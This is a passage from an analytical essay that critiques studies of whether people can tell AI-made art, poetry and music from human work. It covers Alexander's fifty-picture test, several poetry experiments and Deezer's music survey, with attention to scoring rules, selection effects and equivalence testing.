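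### Style as a misleading cue

Alexander had warned respondents not to assume that a picture was made by a human because it looked like an oil painting, or by AI because it looked digital, but they did so anyway. He calculated that, given an even mixture of human and AI pictures in each style, they would have judged 75 per cent of the 19th-century pictures human, but only 31 per cent of the digital ones.

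Guessing by style is sensible outside the test. Nearly all the 19th-century-style pictures people had seen before image generators arrived were painted by humans, and much of the AI art they had seen since looked digital. Alexander removed this link between style and origin by including similar numbers of human and AI pictures in each style. Someone who judged by style alone would score about 50 per cent and make many confident mistakes in both directions. Only 16 per cent of respondents judged *Victorian Megaship*, a digital picture by the human artist Mitchell Stuart, to be human, while 84 per cent judged an Impressionist-style AI street scene by Galler to be human.

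In signal detection terms, respondents had a response bias that changed direction with the style of the picture. This lowers the overall score slightly. On a test with equal numbers of 19th-century and digital pictures, respondents with a d′ of 1 within each style would score 69 per cent without bias and about 66 per cent with the biases that Alexander reports. Sorting by style probably lowered his respondents' scores by a few points, but most of their difficulty must have come from failing to see a difference between human and AI pictures of the same style.

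Single features also misled people. About 60 per cent thought AI had made Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, painted in 1827. The temple in it bears Homer's name in Greek letters, which look like gibberish to an English reader, and gibberish was a well-known sign of AI. Alexander noticed the text only after choosing the painting, and kept the painting because he was curious how people would interpret it.

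According to Astral Codex Ten, respondents did worst on Impressionism. Majorities judged every AI-generated Impressionist picture human, while respondents split almost evenly on the only human one, Paul Gauguin's *Entrance to the Village of Osny*. This apparent reversal depends on a single human painting. If the test had used a Monet instead, a majority might well have recognised it as human, and the finding would have been the less surprising one that people took all Impressionist pictures for human. Like the one EMI piece at Oregon, the single Gauguin is too small a sample, and it also affects the test's best-known result.

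### The vote for a favourite

After judging the fifty pictures, respondents named their favourite. Six of the ten most popular were AI-made, including the top two, and Alexander concluded that most people slightly preferred AI art to human art. Read Max reports that others went further, including a podcaster who said that the test "proves AI is creative".

A vote for one favourite out of fifty is weak evidence for such conclusions. The winner, Galler's *Riverside Cafe*, an AI picture of a café in an Impressionist style, received 642 of 9,172 votes, so 93 per cent of voters preferred another picture. Voters gave no opinion of the 49 pictures they didn't choose. Someone who loved one AI picture, disliked the other 25 and admired all 24 human works would still have counted as a voter for AI. Like choosing the best of a batch, voting for a favourite rewards extremes, so a picture that one person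 in ten adores and everyone else dislikes can beat one that everybody finds very good.

The share of all votes is a better measure than the top ten, because it doesn't depend on which pictures happened to fall just inside the list. Chen and colleagues found that AI pictures made up about 52 per cent of the pictures and received 55.6 per cent of the votes, an average of 196 votes for each AI picture and 170 for each human one. Individual pictures varied so widely in popularity that this difference has a standard error of roughly 39 votes. Another set of fifty pictures, chosen in the same way, could easily have reversed it.

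Impressionism may account for the whole difference. Most of the best-loved AI pictures were in that style, and Alexander acknowledges that his set happened to contain more AI than human Impressionism. A respondent who loved Impressionism could choose among several AI pictures or vote for the Gauguin, which got 41 votes. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten was not surprised that imitations of Monet and Van Gogh did well, since people really like their work and the test contained none of it. Other readers saw Monet's poppy fields in *Green Hills* and Van Gogh's café terrace in *Riverside Cafe*. The AI pictures benefited from the appeal of painters whose own work was not in the test. However, their famous works would have been hard to include, since many respondents would have recognised them.

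Alexander checked this by removing all the Impressionist pictures from the ranking. Human works then took the top two places, an AI picture came third, and four of the new top ten were AI pictures, down from six. He takes this as a sign that the preference mostly survives, but the total votes suggest otherwise. He doesn't list the pictures he removed, but leaving out *Riverside Cafe*, *Leafy Lane*, *Green Hills*, *Paris Scene* and the Gauguin reproduces the ranking he describes. Without those five, AI pictures make up 49 per cent of the set and receive 44 per cent of the votes, an average of 145 each against 175 for the human pictures.

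This recount discards the people who voted for the removed pictures, and nobody knows what they would have chosen instead. A defender of AI art could also object that it removes AI's best work. Perhaps the generators were good at Impressionism, a possibility Alexander also raises. The test cannot settle this, because it had only one Gauguin on the human side. The recount still shows that the overall preference depended on four pictures, all by the same person.

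The method of counting also affects the result for the people who disliked AI art most. Alexander reports that among the 1,278 who said they loathed it, the top two favourites and half of the top ten were still AI-made, and he presents this as evidence that they preferred it without knowing. By share of votes they did not, since Chen and colleagues found that 47 per cent of this group's favourites were AI-made, less than the 52 per cent that random choices would give. Alexander generously suggests that these people may be tired of seeing so many bad AI pictures in one house style. If so, his test could hardly prove them wrong, because he had removed the bad pictures and the house style from it.

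Respondents' beliefs about who made the pictures may also have affected their votes for a favourite, as Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* suggested in 2026 about a newspaper quiz on AI prose. If so, the Impressionist pictures gained votes partly because respondents thought of Impressionism as a human style. By the time they chose a favourite, respondents had already judged whether a human or an AI made each of the fifty pictures.

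### Artists' scores and the five scores of 49

Professional artists averaged 66 per cent, people who hated AI art averaged 64 per cent, and people in both groups averaged 68 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for all respondents. The eight-point advantage of those in both groups amounts to four more correct answers out of fifty. The artists were self-described and had chosen to take part, so their scores are weak evidence about artists in general, but they suggest that people with training could see some of the difference between human and AI pictures.

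Alexander was especially fond of an AI picture of a ruined gateway by Piotr Binkowski. A friend of his who makes digital art under the name Ilzo found it especially bad. She told him that details in real pictures have a logic to them, whereas the ornaments on this gate did not resemble anything, even allowing for wear, and discs that should have matched differed in size and colour. She added that human artists who don't know what a detail should be leave it vague.

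Alexander had thought such pictures were well camouflaged, but 91 per cent of respondents identified the gateway as AI. He also says that he chose one of many good science-fiction pictures by Wise, saw people spot it easily, and kept wondering whether some of the others were better. His judgement of what would fool people was evidently far from perfect, so he gained less from selecting than someone with perfect judgement would have.

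Five people got the highest score, 49 out of 50, which luck cannot explain. If all 11,000 participants had tossed a coin for each picture, the chance of at least one of them doing so well would be about one in two billion. If they had all been as good as the artists who hated AI art, and all the pictures had been equally hard, the chance would still be only about one in 900. These five either had exceptional skill or had information that the others lacked.

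The second possibility is real, because the answers were public while the test was still open. Astral Codex Ten's announcement promised an answer key in the comments and asked people not to read them until they had finished. The key was in rot13, a code that shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet and is quick to reverse. Readers also discussed individual pictures in the comments. Chen and colleagues warn that nobody can rule out repeat entries or respondents who had seen such discussions. People with the right knowledge could also identify the origin of a few pictures, such as a human-made one with accurate symbols from the game Warhammer.

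The absence of perfect scores is mild evidence against simple copying. Alexander added a portrait late, and a reader noticed that it was missing from the key. Someone who copied that key would have had to guess the fiftieth answer, so copying should have produced about as many perfect scores as scores of 49. However, a cheat might have made one deliberate mistake or found a later version of the key.

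Alexander says he cannot predict how the five would do on a retest. Settling the question would require one, with new pictures and no published answers. If the five did as well again, that would show that the pictures still differed in ways a person could see, even after all the exclusions.

Skipped pictures explain some of the other high percentages. *AI Art Turing Test* (2024) points out that Alexander ignored them when he calculated scores, so people could raise theirs by skipping whatever they were unsure of. Its author rebuilt the test as a website that counts skipped pictures as wrong. Someone who answers 40 of the 50 pictures and gets 30 right scores 75 per cent under Alexander's rule and 60 per cent on the website. One reader reported skipping nine pictures, nearly all of them abstract or modern, because those styles meant nothing to him.

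### Selection on both sides

Read Max accuses Alexander of rigging the test by asking people to tell the AI pictures most like human art from the human pictures most like AI art. The natural reply is that he selected on both sides. Human art reaches museums through centuries of selection, so it would be odd to compare it with a generator's first output. If he removed the mistakes from the AI pictures and the telltale features from the human ones, the test fairly measured whether people can recognise AI by its style.

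A reader of Astral Codex Ten compared the picture test to a blind tasting of the best Californian wines against the best French ones. Such a tasting can refute the claim that only France makes good wine, but it cannot show that Californian wine could replace French wine or that people would generally confuse the two. Similarly, the picture test is good evidence that AI can be used to make something attractive, but it does not show how often people would mistake ordinary AI pictures for human ones.

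The wine comparison works for preference, because each region's best wines compete, but it works less well for detection. Another reader objected that Alexander had chosen AI pictures that resembled human art and human pictures that resembled AI art. This is like choosing the Californian wines that taste most French and the French wines that taste most Californian. Such selection moves the score towards chance, however different the two kinds of work usually are, and the effect is stronger when it is applied to both sides. In Turing's game, the human player knows about the test and may do whatever a machine would find difficult, whereas Alexander left out the human works that did so.

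The fifty-picture test was incomplete even as a test of style, because Alexander excluded the DALL-E house style on the grounds that people recognise it. He also showed the paintings as photographs on a screen. Read Max notes that the original of Ingres's Homer measures about 12 by 16 feet, and that a compressed image removes the size and texture that would tell a visitor to the Louvre it was a painting. Alexander's own summary is narrower than his readers' defence of him. He says the test showed that most people have a hard time identifying AI art from subtle differences in style and quality, and that real life usually offers other clues.

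People can also score low on randomly chosen pictures. *ArtBrain* (2024) drew 25 human and 25 AI pictures at random from a dataset covering ten styles. People identified only 53.8 per cent correctly, fewer than in Alexander's test, while a computer classifier got 98 per cent on the same pictures. Alexander's respondents might therefore have struggled with a random sample too. The two scores come from different people, generators and collections of pictures, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of hand-picking. Measuring that effect would require showing comparable groups a random set and a hand-picked set from the same pool, as Köbis and Mossink did with their poems.

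## When readers fail to tell poems apart: what "indistinguishable" means

Porter and Machery's title calls AI poetry "indistinguishable from human-written poetry". Similar claims still make headlines, such as the German news agency dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). "Indistinguishable" can mean that readers in general see no difference or that the texts contain none, and a score near 50 per cent does not by itself establish either.

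### A poet trained in a workshop

In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) describe coaching GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write Hebrew poetry. They held fourteen sessions of about two hours each over seven months. In each session they introduced one principle, asked for poems that applied it, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the principle for use in later sessions. Early sessions dealt with clichés, vocabulary and punctuation, and later ones with metaphor, biblical allusion and current events. The researchers never retrained the model, so the coaching worked only through the text they gave it. At their request, the model produced a pen name, Naomi Efron.

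By the end, GPT-4 could write free verse in the style of contemporary Israeli poets, but attempts to teach it regular rhyme and metre failed. Readers might have found it much easier to tell the poems apart if the test had used the rhymed classics of Hebrew poetry.

Tohar and colleagues asked the model for 30 poems without any instructions about style. They kept 20, chosen to avoid near-duplicates and cover more subjects, then lost two to recording problems. This selection distorts the test less than picking the best poems would, but it can still remove a clue to the poems' origin, because a model's poems often resemble one another. The human set was 20 poems of similar length by established poets.

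Fifty humanities students and graduates from an online panel each judged six poems, three by humans and three by a machine, without knowing the split. They read each poem, heard a trained reader perform it, and answered a simple question about its content. The researchers excluded anyone who answered a question wrong. Readers called 54 per cent of the human poems human (81 of 150) and 52 per cent of the machine poems human (78 of 150). Their mean accuracy was 51 per cent, and their d′ was about 0.05. The test included no poems by an uncoached GPT-4, so it does not show whether the workshop made a difference.

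### Why a score near chance does not show equality

Tohar and colleagues report that readers' accuracy did not differ significantly from 50 per cent (p = 0.75). If the readers were all guessing, a score at least this far from 50 per cent would occur by chance about three times in four. The result therefore fits guessing very well, but it also fits a weak ability to tell the poems apart, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from 44.8 to 57.2 per cent. If readers were really right 55 per cent of the time, a test of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three.

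Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call treating "not significant" as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

No experiment can prove that accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, which is why researchers use equivalence tests. The usual method sets a margin Δ and tests two hypotheses: that true accuracy is 50 per cent minus Δ or lower, and that it is 50 per cent plus Δ or higher. If the data reject both, true accuracy probably lies between the two limits. For a mean accuracy M, a standard deviation SD and N readers, Lakens's formulas become

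t(lower) = (M − 0.5 + Δ) / (SD/√N)

t(upper) = (M − 0.5 − Δ) / (SD/√N)

Tohar and colleagues report a mean of 0.510 and a standard deviation of 0.219 for 50 readers, so the standard error is 0.219/√50, or 0.031.

| Margin | Accuracy that counts as guessing | Test against the lower limit | Test against the upper limit | Equivalent to guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 40–60% | t = 3.55, p < 0.001 | t = −2.91, p = 0.003 | Yes |
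| ±5 points | 45–55% | t = 1.94, p = 0.03 | t = −1.29, p = 0.10 | No |

The 90 per cent confidence interval is a quicker way to reach the same result. The level is 90 rather than 95 per cent because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5 per cent risk of error. Here the interval runs from about 46 to 56 per cent, which fits inside 40–60 but extends past 55. The data rule out a true accuracy of 45 per cent but not one of 55 per cent, so these readers may well have had a slight ability to recognise the machine's poems.

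Whether the wider margin is good enough depends on the claim. Suppose that readers judge 60 per cent of human poems and 40 per cent of machine poems to be human. Their accuracy is 60 per cent, at the edge of the ten-point margin, and their d′ is 0.51. Köbis and Mossink's raters had a d′ of about 0.56 on randomly chosen GPT-2 poems, and nobody would call those poems indistinguishable from human ones. The ten-point margin also sounds stricter than it is, because ten points of accuracy above chance correspond to a twenty-point gap between the two rates. The digital poet would fail a ten-point margin on the gap itself, since the 90 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +12 points.

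A magazine editor who wants to screen submissions by eye could reasonably accept the ten-point margin, because an unbiased editor with 60 per cent accuracy would reject four in ten of the human poems, which would make the skill useless for screening. Someone studying whether readers notice any difference at all would need a much narrower margin. Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to justify the margin by its practical consequences and to state it prominently. Tohar and colleagues set none, so both margins in the table were chosen after the study, and a sceptic could distrust anyone who now chose the wider one.

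When theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests setting the equivalence margin at the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. With 50 readers that is about ±9 points, and the data also establish equivalence within that margin, but it reflects the sample size and has nothing to do with poetry. By Lakens's approximation, if readers are guessing, an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence within ten points takes about 41 readers, and within five points about 165. Giving each reader more poems would also make a narrower margin easier to establish. Six coin tosses per person would produce a standard deviation of 0.204, so most of the observed 0.219 probably comes from how few poems each reader judged.

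One weakness of an equivalence test is that people who click at random will pass it. The panel paid readers for finishing the questionnaire, not for correct answers. The content questions show that readers paid attention to the poems, but not that they thought hard about who wrote them. Köbis and Mossink's random GPT-2 poems were a useful safeguard because they showed that raters under the same conditions could tell poems apart when the difference was large enough.

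*Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence, claiming that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance with human poets". Sixteen people with some knowledge of English poetry made 240 judgements of AI poems and 80 of human poems. They were right 45 per cent of the time about the AI poems and 42.5 per cent of the time about the human ones. This means they called human poems AI-made more often than they did AI poems, 57.5 per cent of the time against 45. The gap could be due to chance, but it does little to support the claim of balance.

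The same paper cites a "severely low" F1-score of 0.28 for recognising human poems. F1 combines the share of human poems that readers identified with the share of their "human" answers that were right, so it depends on the ratio of human to AI poems. With three AI poems for every human one, tossing a coin gives an F1 of about 0.33. The paper also counts 30 AI poems that no reader detected, but three readers tossing coins would all miss a given AI poem one time in eight.

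### A rule that sorts the poems

Porter and Machery's readers scored slightly below chance at telling poets' work from machine imitations, although the two differ in an obvious way. According to Davis, the researchers chose five fairly short and not very well-known poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality. Each reader was given one poet's name and judged whether each of ten poems was by that poet or an imitation. Two thirds of the readers were not at all familiar with their poet.

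Davis found that ChatGPT's imitations used very few forms. He excluded one poem that only quoted the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49 poems, 42 are in four-line stanzas, five are Shakespearean sonnets and two are single couplets. Even the imitations of Whitman, who is famous for free verse, are in rhymed four-line stanzas.

He then proposed a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies 43 of the 49 ChatGPT poems and 44 of the 50 human ones, or 88 per cent overall. The six human poems it gets wrong are one by Allen Ginsberg and all five of the real Shakespeare sonnets. In signal detection terms, the rule has a d′ of about 2.3, while the readers' accuracy corresponds to about −0.17. The poems were easy to tell apart, but the readers did not know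 what to look for.

Davis wrote the rule after seeing which poems were which, so it may have fit chance features of that collection. He therefore tried it on the 702 poems in a 1987 Oxford anthology, where it was right 85 per cent of the time. This confirms that most anthologised human poems don't follow the pattern. The anthology contains no machine poems, so this check could not show whether ChatGPT would keep writing in four-line stanzas.

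A larger study, *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024), provides evidence for that side. The researchers generated 2,880 poems each with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared them with about 3,700 poems from two poetry websites.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human poets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems with at least one four-line stanza | 70.4% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 90.2% | 89.5% | 65.0% |
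| Average share of rhymed lines | 63.9% | 65.2% | 29.5% |

In an equal mix of GPT-3.5 and human poems, a reader who attributed every poem with a four-line stanza to the machine would be right 76 per cent of the time. That is high given that the prompts asked for 24 forms and styles, including haiku and prose poems. When Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a limerick of social commentary, they got five rhymed four-line stanzas. Certain words also recurred often in the models' poems, and either "echo" or "whisper" appears in three quarters of GPT-4's.

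Such clues may not last. Walsh and colleagues stress that the prompt strongly influences the style, and Davis's rule would not work on Naomi Efron's free verse. But Tohar and colleagues found other habits in the 50 poems of the Efron collection, which use the word "between" unusually often and turn abstractions into objects, such as "a drawer of years". A reader who saw three of the poems, unlabelled and mixed with three by different people, had little chance to notice these habits. Human poets have habits too, and nobody has tested whether those in the Efron poems would show that a machine wrote them.

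Research in other languages also suggests that texts can differ in ways readers miss. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four people with more than ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry judged the same 600 poems and did worse than software that measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. Four readers are too few to represent well-schooled readers in general, however many poems they judge. The title of a study of Japanese texts gives a similar result: *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*. Stylometry is the statistical analysis of writing style.

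### Czech readers and unexpected rhymes

Readers can also notice a clue and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, cut Czech poems at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza. They used whatever it produced, because they wanted to test the kind of low-effort text likely to fill the internet. The human items were the poems' actual next stanzas. Each of 126 readers judged 16 stanzas and never saw both the human and machine versions of one. Some of the poems were contemporary, mostly in free verse, and others were nonsense poetry, which usually rhymes.

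The readers were right 45.8 per cent of the time. Marklová and colleagues describe this as chance level, but their 95 per cent interval, 43.3 to 48.3 per cent, excludes 50. The result is precise enough to count against guessing, unlike the imprecise result that Tohar and colleagues treated as evidence of guessing. Lakens points out that a score can differ significantly from chance and still be equivalent to it within a stated margin. This score is equivalent to chance within a margin of ten percentage points, but not within five.

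The interval accounts for the choice of readers but not the choice of stanzas. If stanzas vary in difficulty by the 15 points assumed earlier for the Bach contests, using a sample of 32 widens the interval to roughly 40–52 per cent, which again includes chance. The result for the contemporary poems is harder to dismiss. Readers were right about only 40.2 per cent of them, against 51.4 per cent of the nonsense poems. Even after allowing for variation between stanzas, and assuming that half of the stanzas were contemporary, the upper limit of the interval for these poems is just below 50 per cent.

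Readers also rated how much each stanza rhymed. For nonsense poems the ratings were almost identical, 1.54 for the AI's stanzas and 1.53 for the human ones. For contemporary poems the AI's stanzas scored 1.08 and the human ones 0.31. GPT-4.5 had added rhymes to poems that had none, much as ChatGPT had done to Whitman. Readers noticed the rhymes, but their ratings had no measurable connection with whether they identified the author correctly. They also thought the AI's contemporary stanzas made more sense, 2.49 against 1.61, and they tended to attribute stanzas that made sense to people. A real stanza from the middle of a difficult poem may make little sense by itself, so cutting up the poems could have made readers more likely to mistake the AI's stanzas for human ones and the reverse.

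### Would labelled examples help?

Davis agrees with Porter and Machery that their readers probably had a false idea of what AI poetry is like. He is almost sure the readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five labelled examples each of human and AI poetry. He doubts the experiment would be worth running, because he considers the differences so obvious.

The nearest available test used prose as well as other kinds of text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. GPT-4o wrote one passage in each pair and a person wrote the other. One group saw their results only at the end. The other group learned the right answer after every pair, without any explanation of what to look for. The group with feedback got 65.1 per cent right, against 55.4 per cent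 for the group without it, and improved as they went along.

Feedback taught people, among other things, to distrust ease of reading, which was a misleading clue. Without feedback, their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when the human passage was the one they found easier to read, which suggests that they took easy reading as a sign of a human author. With feedback, the ratio fell to about 3.4. People without feedback also did worst when they felt most certain, scoring below 50 per cent in those cases.

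This supports Davis's diagnosis but makes his prediction less certain. A score of 65 per cent is well short of "very high", although it includes the early pairs, which people judged before they had learned much. Poetry readers might learn faster, because ChatGPT-3.5's stanzas are probably more regular than the clues in a mixture of genres. Milička and colleagues cite two earlier studies of training. In one, labelled examples helped but written instructions alone had no significant effect. In the other, feedback did not help.

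Regular use of AI may help people learn to recognize its text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports in its title that such people are "accurate and robust detectors" of AI text. Milička and colleagues, however, found no measurable link between accuracy and how often people said they used AI for any purpose. Using it specifically for writing may teach people more about its style.

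### The case for untrained readers

Readers trained to spot AI poems are the wrong sample for testing whether the public would notice one, because most people who come across an AI poem haven't been given a list of ChatGPT's habits. Nine in ten of Porter and Machery's readers read poetry a few times a year or less, which may be typical of the general public. Even Davis, who thinks the real Whitman poem is incomparably better than the imitation, grants that preferring the cheerful, shallow imitation "may be perfectly reasonable".

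A result from untrained readers still describes those readers at one moment, not the poems, and it may go out of date as they see more AI writing. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. According to George Orwell's account, some students praised a piece of bombast by Alfred Noyes, while a magnificent sonnet by John Donne got a chilly reception. Their verdicts revealed a good deal about how they read, but did not show that Noyes was as good a poet as Donne.

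The choice of human poets also matters. Davis suggests that readers might have liked the human poems more if the study had used popular poets such as Longfellow, Housman, Kipling and Dorothy Parker. Those poets often wrote in regular rhymed stanzas, so his rule would have misclassified many more of their poems as ChatGPT's.

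## Two music tests of 2025: scoring, pairing and exclusions

A scoring rule can make listeners look worse than they are. The music-streaming company Deezer (2025) announced that 97 per cent of people "can't tell the difference" between fully AI-generated and human-made music. The figure came from an online Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, who heard two AI tracks and one human track and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. Journalists were still repeating the figure in August 2026, when BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* reported that only 3 per cent of listeners could tell the two kinds apart.

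### All three right or a fail

Deezer and Ipsos arrived at the 97 percent figure by passing only listeners who judged all three tracks correctly, according to O'Brien's article in The Verge, *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. Someone who got two right failed, just like someone who got none. If a listener has the same chance p of being right on each track, and the three answers are independent, the chance of passing is p³.

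| Chance of being right on each track | Chance of passing | Share who "can't tell" |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 3% | 97% |
| 50% (coin toss) | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 34% | 66% |
| 90% | 73% | 27% |

Listeners who were right 70 per cent of the time would have a real ability to hear the difference, yet two thirds of them would fail. Even at 90 per cent, more than a quarter would fail.

The effect of Deezer's all-correct rule grows with the number of items. In Lancaster University's *Music editions*, an open online quiz, people hear nine samples of singing and get a point for each one they judge correctly. By July 2026 the average over 883 responses was 4.92 points, or 54.6 per cent. Participants chose to take part, so they may not resemble the public, but their average is too far above the 4.5 expected from guessing to be due to chance. Under Deezer's rule, a person with 54.6 per cent accuracy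 would pass the nine-sample quiz about one time in 230, and the headline would be that over 99 per cent of people can't tell the difference.

If the three tracks were equally hard and listeners' answers were independent, Deezer's 3 per cent pass rate implies an accuracy of about 31 per cent per track, the cube root of 0.03. If the tracks were not equally hard, the average could be higher. For example, if 80 per cent of listeners were right about each of two tracks and only 5 per cent about the third, about 3 per cent would still get all three right, but the average accuracy would be 55 per cent. Without independence, the average could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if the 97 per cent who failed got no tracks right, to 68 per cent, if they all got two right.

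Some reports also misdescribed what listeners had failed to do. The Independent wrote that 97 per cent failed "to pick the human-made music". Listeners choosing one of the three tracks at random would find the human one a third of the time, so a 97 per cent failure rate would be far worse than chance. Under the actual rule, listeners failed even if they recognised the human track but also mistook one AI track for human.

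### How a score can fall below guessing

If all 9,000 people had tossed coins, about 1,125 would have passed. Deezer's figure corresponds to about 270, which is too few to be explained by bad luck. The published figures aren't enough to choose between the several possible explanations.

A tendency to answer "human" makes a listener more likely to fail. Two of the three tracks were AI-generated, so a listener who hears no difference but answers "human" 80 per cent of the time will pass with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2 per cent. The same tendency would be sensible in everyday listening, since Deezer estimated that fully AI-generated music accounted for about 0.5 per cent of streams on its service. Anyone who gave the same answer three times, from conviction or to finish the survey quickly, was certain to fail.

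A single misleading track could have the same effect. If listeners guessed on two tracks and only 12 per cent were right about the third, 3 per cent would pass. The human track may have been the misleading one. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three tracks were rock, and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. The sound of a 55-year-old recording might have revealed that it was human, or listeners might have mistaken its oddities for a machine's errors. With only three tracks, as at Oregon, one unusual choice of track can determine the result.

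"Don't know" answers could also explain the 3 per cent pass rate. If the questionnaire allowed them and Ipsos counted them as wrong, listeners who answered "don't know" 38 per cent of the time and otherwise guessed at random would pass at that rate. The wording may also have affected the results. A listener who thought a band had used AI only for the vocals would be right to say the track was not "fully" AI-generated.

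Deezer's announcement omits the track names, the length of the excerpts, the answer options and the results for each track. It also leaves out how many people got two right and whether participants knew how many tracks were AI-generated. It mentions separate scorecards for the eight countries, but a breakdown by country would not supply this information. A count of how many people gave each combination of answers would supply most of it.

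### The Verge's ten listeners

O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people with the same prompt. One person got all three right, and 13 of the 30 individual answers (43 per cent) were correct. He found this "much less dire" than the official result. Most of the improvement comes from counting answers instead of people, since 43 per cent is still below the 50 per cent that coin tosses would average.

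Thirty answers are too few to show that his listeners did worse than guessing. Coin tosses would produce 13 or fewer correct answers about three times in ten. A bias towards answering "human" could also explain the score, because two thirds of the tracks were AI-generated. Someone who heard no difference and answered "human" 70 per cent of the time would get 43 per cent right on average. The single pass doesn't contradict Deezer's figure. If 3 per cent of people can pass, about a quarter of groups of ten will include at least one of them.

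Several listeners told O'Brien that one song was so terrible, and so obviously AI, that they suspected a trap and guessed it was real. They had recognised the song as AI but were wrong about the tester's intentions. Porter and Machery's readers, by contrast, probably misunderstood what AI poems are like. The same suspicion may have lowered scores in the main survey, but ten people are too few to show how common it was.

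### Deezer's interest in labels

Deezer has a commercial reason to publicise the idea that people can't recognise AI music by ear, because its tools for detecting, labelling and filtering that music are worth more if listeners can't do the job themselves. It labels AI tracks on its service, and in December 2024 it applied for two patents on detection methods. According to SoundGuys, Billboard uses Deezer's tagging system to identify AI-generated songs in its charts. Deezer has since offered its detector to users of other streaming services, as reported in *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms* (Dent, 2026). It also plans a switch that excludes AI music from searches, announced for the end of the year in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

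Deezer's only published score uses the strictest pass mark available, which also produces the most dramatic headline. The result may still be correct, and Deezer gave its tracks to a journalist who wanted to check it.

The survey began with the listening test, which may have affected later answers. Respondents evidently learned their results, since 71 per cent said the results surprised them. Eighty per cent agreed that fully AI-generated music should carry a clear label, but people who have just learned that they failed a test may be keener on labels than they were before it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) also reports 80 per cent support in a new survey a year later, this time for labelling AI-assisted music as well. To measure the test's influence, Ipsos would have had to ask some people about labels before playing them anything.

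### Random pairs and similar pairs

*Echoes of Humanity*, by Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, appeared two months before Deezer's survey and gives far more detail. The researchers took their AI songs from posts made between July 2023 and February 2025 on a Reddit forum where people share their Suno music. Their human songs came from a 2019 collection of music by independent artists on the website Jamendo. The collection predates Suno, so we can safely assume that people made these songs.

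The researchers had no part in making the AI songs, so they could not tailor them to the test. They describe the songs as "non-curated", but Reddit users had already chosen which of their songs to post. Köbis and Mossink measured the effect of this kind of selection with poems. Here, thousands of users did the selecting and left no record of what they rejected.

Each participant heard four pairs of songs, each with one AI song and one human song. Two pairs came from a random pool of five AI songs and five human songs, with one AI song and one human song in each of five genres: pop, rock, hip-hop, electronic music and metal. A computer paired these songs anew for each participant, so a hip-hop song might be paired with a metal song. The other two pairs came from a list of ten fixed pairs of similar songs. The order of the pairs and of the songs within each pair was random. Because everyone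 judged both kinds of pair, the design is a crossover trial, in which each person serves as their own control.

To find similar songs, the researchers used CLAP, a model that converts a recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. Recordings that sound alike should have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, and equals 1 when they are identical. The researchers kept pairs in the same genre that scored at least 0.8, which fewer than 2.5 per cent of pairs did. From these they picked the ten most similar pairs that met their rules on length and lyrics and did not reuse a song.

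*Humanness Percept*, de Sousa and Figueiredo's thesis on the same experiment, gives the cut-off as 0.85, while the conference poster for *Echoes of Humanity* describes it as the most similar quarter of pairs. The difference may not matter, since the researchers chose pairs from the top of the ranking anyway. None of the three versions reports whether people also heard the pairs as similar.

### One set of answers, three scores

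Participants could answer that the first song was AI, that the second was, that both were, that neither was, or that they couldn't say. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so only the first two options could be right. Participants chose one of those two in 57 per cent of their 1,232 answers. They chose "both" in 20 per cent, "neither" in 16 per cent and "can't say" in 7 per cent.

The paper's main results count only the 57 per cent of answers that named one song. Among these, participants picked the right song 53 per cent of the time in random pairs, 66 per cent in similar pairs and 60 per cent overall. An appendix gives the score for all answers, which is 34 per cent. The main text's statement that listeners "are no better than random guessing" on random pairs therefore applies only to listeners who named one song.

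A third method is to score each song separately, as O'Brien did. A person who answers "both" gets one out of two, because they correctly identified the AI song but misjudged the human one. A person who answers "neither" also gets one out of two, because they correctly identified only the human song.

| How the answers are scored | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers that name one song | 60% | 50% |
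| All answers, with "both", "neither" and "can't say" as wrong | 34% | 28.5% |
| Each song separately, without "can't say" | 56% | 50% |

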